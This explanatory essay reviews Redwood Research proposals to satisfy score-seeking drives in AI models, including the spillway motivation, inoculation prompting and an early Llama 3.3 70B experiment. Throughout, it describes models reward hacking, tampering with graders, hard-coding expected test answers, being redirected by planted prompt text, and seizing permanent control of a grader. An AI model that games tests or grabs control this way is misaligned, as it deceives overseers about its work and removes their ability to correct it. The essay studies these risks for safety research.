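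Early readers of the proposal disagreed most about whether satisfying the drive would make an agent less useful. Some saw no reason why it would, while others were almost certain that it would. Redwood Research replies that developers can measure any loss of usefulness before they deploy a satisfied agent widely, and that a little extra training might remove it.

Extra training could also undo the satiation, because getting the agent to work hard for the last point may require making it care more about that point. Suppose the agent comes to value the last point at 10 and still values the grant at 9. Honest work is then worth 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 13, while tampering is worth 0.8 × 19 = 15.2, so the agent tampers again. Redwood Research acknowledges this risk and suggests readjusting the grants after training, but that would fail if no grant that is easy to provide satisfied the agent any longer.

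Redwood Research also argues that laziness would be reassuring. An agent devoted purely to its score should work as hard for the last point as for all ten, so an agent that slackens probably isn't single-minded enough to plan a takeover. This holds only if effort doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The agent in the example slackens because it has correctly compared 0.2 with 0.5, and it could use the same kind of comparison to plan a takeover.

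### What the other motives are

Satisfying some of an agent's motives strengthens the rest, including bad ones. Redwood Research gives the example of an agent whose unwanted motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent a desire for power. Once its developers satisfy the easy ones, the desire for power is the only unwanted motive still acting on it. Similarly, a government that feeds its opponents gives them more time to organise a rebellion.

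The easily satisfied motives would still make such an agent much more afraid of being caught than one that wanted only power, since it would lose what developers give it to satisfy them. But before relying on satiation, developers need good evidence that nearly all of an agent's unwanted motives are easy to satisfy, which is much harder to get than evidence that one of them is. Satiation could also make the remaining motives harder to find. An agent that no longer cheats for its score gives researchers fewer examples of misbehaviour to study, and developers who can explain an odd action as a harmless preference may stop investigating it.

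### Whether the agent believes the promise

A promise is worth less to an agent that doubts it. If the agent in the table sees a 20 per cent chance of never getting the promised 10, and expects nothing in that case, the promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as tampering.

An agent has good reason to doubt what its developers tell it, because they control most of what it sees and can train false beliefs into it. Højmark and colleagues warn that models can already be suspicious of claims in a prompt. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to keep their promises even in small experiments and to set up arrangements that make those promises hard to break.

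Too much trust also causes problems. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. A model that believes any note about its score would be easy to satisfy, but anyone who could put text in its prompt could also redirect it.

Even a trusted promise stops being enough once an agent is sufficiently powerful. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure of receiving a promised reward of 10, so the promise is worth 9.9. Trying to take permanent control of its grader, with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, would be worth 9.99. A modest aversion to harming people would outweigh the gain of 0.09, but an agent that cared only about its score would have no such aversion. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, a post about the attack on Hugging Face,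 concludes that disempowering people will eventually be the most reliable way for score-seeking models to get a high score, even if people would happily grant it. Redwood Research agrees that satiation won't restrain vastly superhuman systems, but hopes to use it on earlier ones to get honest help with making their successors safe.

### Building a drive that developers can satisfy

Satiation works only if a drive causes the bad behaviour, and many shortcuts may be habits instead. A model that has learned to end a program early to make difficult tests appear to pass may keep doing so no matter how often its developers assure it of a perfect score.

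Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes that, before reinforcement learning starts, developers teach a model to want a high score on its current task and to regard this as acceptable during training. When a flawed test later rewards cheating, the training update should strengthen this motive rather than a taste for deception or power, much as a dam's spillway releases flood water through a safe channel before it can damage the dam. Once the model is in use, the developers would tell it that its score will be 1, the maximum, whatever it does.

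Suppose the model can't get a program to pass its tests. In training, it would end the program early to get the score. In use, it would reason that the score is already certain, try to repair the program, and tell the user if it couldn't.

The motive needs several properties for this to work:

- A score of 1 has to satisfy it completely. Redwood Research compares the model to a student who cares about what the marking scheme says their essay deserves, even if the teacher writes down the wrong grade. Developers could then satisfy the model just by telling it how they score its work, without storing a number anywhere.
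- The model has to believe what its developers tell it about scoring, and ignore scores that anyone else offers.
- It should care only about the current task, so that it has no reason to sacrifice this score for a better one later.
- The motive has to stay the same through long use, new information and attempts by outsiders to change it.

The model also needs better motives to act on once its wish for a score is satisfied. Redwood Research is unsure that any would remain. Score-seeking alone is enough to earn full reward in training, so it could displace the model's other motives. Rewarding kindness might only teach the model that kindness scores well.

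The promise is hard to word, as Redwood Research's draft of the message to a deployed model shows. In it, Redwood guarantees the model a maximum score if it faithfully attempts its tasks, then says that the model's scoring function gives the maximum unconditionally. A model that noticed the contradiction would have a reason to distrust both statements. Choosing one version would still leave a problem, because an unconditional score doesn't deter dangerous behaviour and a conditional one rewards the model for looking harmless.

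### Permission to cheat

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also try to limit the damage from cheating in training. They instruct a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards, without the instruction. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which permission to cheat greatly reduced other misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. This is probably because a model with permission doesn't learn to associate cheating with being a bad or deceptive agent.

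Redwood Research notes that some models trained this way still cheat later. If the instruction is always there and cheating always earns reward, a model can learn to cheat without taking the instruction into account. A spillway depends on what the model believes before reinforcement learning starts, so developers could use both methods together.

But a spillway could make a model start cheating earlier in training and cheat more often, because the model already has the idea of seeking a score. The model might also learn to use its new skills only to get a score, and then not use them when that drive is satisfied. And a model with one clear goal may plan deception better than one with a collection of bad habits.

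Redwood Research accepts that developers who are confident their model will be well aligned may not want to take these risks. Developers of some models have more to gain than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* (2026) reports that the chance of cheating, as measured by the benchmark CheatBench, is 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 per cent for Grok.

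### An early test of a spillway

The case for satiation rests mostly on argument. The spillway has had one early test, described in *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, on 93 programming problems. Each problem had one test with a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed. The model could see all the tests and could therefore pass by writing the expected answers into its program.

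Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI system with a harmless wish for high scores. Then they gave it 200 examples in which PRISM-4, with its wish unsatisfied, explained its reasoning and cheated. They told the model that its wish was unsatisfied during reinforcement learning and satisfied in the final test. For comparison, they trained other copies with instructions to cheat and removed those instructions for the test.

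| Preparation | Message during reinforcement learning | Cheating in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and examples | The wish for a score is unsatisfied | About 10% |
| Documents only | The wish for a score is unsatisfied | About 100% |
| None | Cheat, without saying how (best version) | About 50% |
| None | Cheat by writing in the expected answers | About 0% |

The spillway did better than general permission to cheat, but the comparison is unfair because only the spillway models were prepared beforehand. Naming the exact cheat worked best, but developers who know the exact cheat can often detect and penalize it anyway. The spillway had a similar advantage, because its 200 examples showed the same kind of cheating that the training later rewarded. The final test used only 10 problems.

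The low cheating rate may have little to do with satisfaction. The prepared model already cheated about 40 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, so it had less cheating left to learn, and its behaviour under the other message may have changed less. Across 95 training runs, the researchers generally found that models which learned more cheating in training also cheated more in the test, though they show six exceptions. Readers of the post suggested that the model might have learned to cheat after one message and not after another, whatever the messages meant. They proposed using two messages that differed by only a few words, or messages unrelated to PRISM-4.

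One of the researchers' own observations supports these readers. When they told the model its wish was unsatisfied, it cheated even on easy problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks. A model that wanted both to score high and to help would have written the honest program, so this one seems to have learned that "unsatisfied" means "cheat", which is all its 200 examples had shown.

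The experiment also couldn't show whether satisfied models become lazy. Every training problem was faulty, so the model learned no useful skills that it could later have failed to use. The researchers point out that not training the model at all would have been the best method in this setting.
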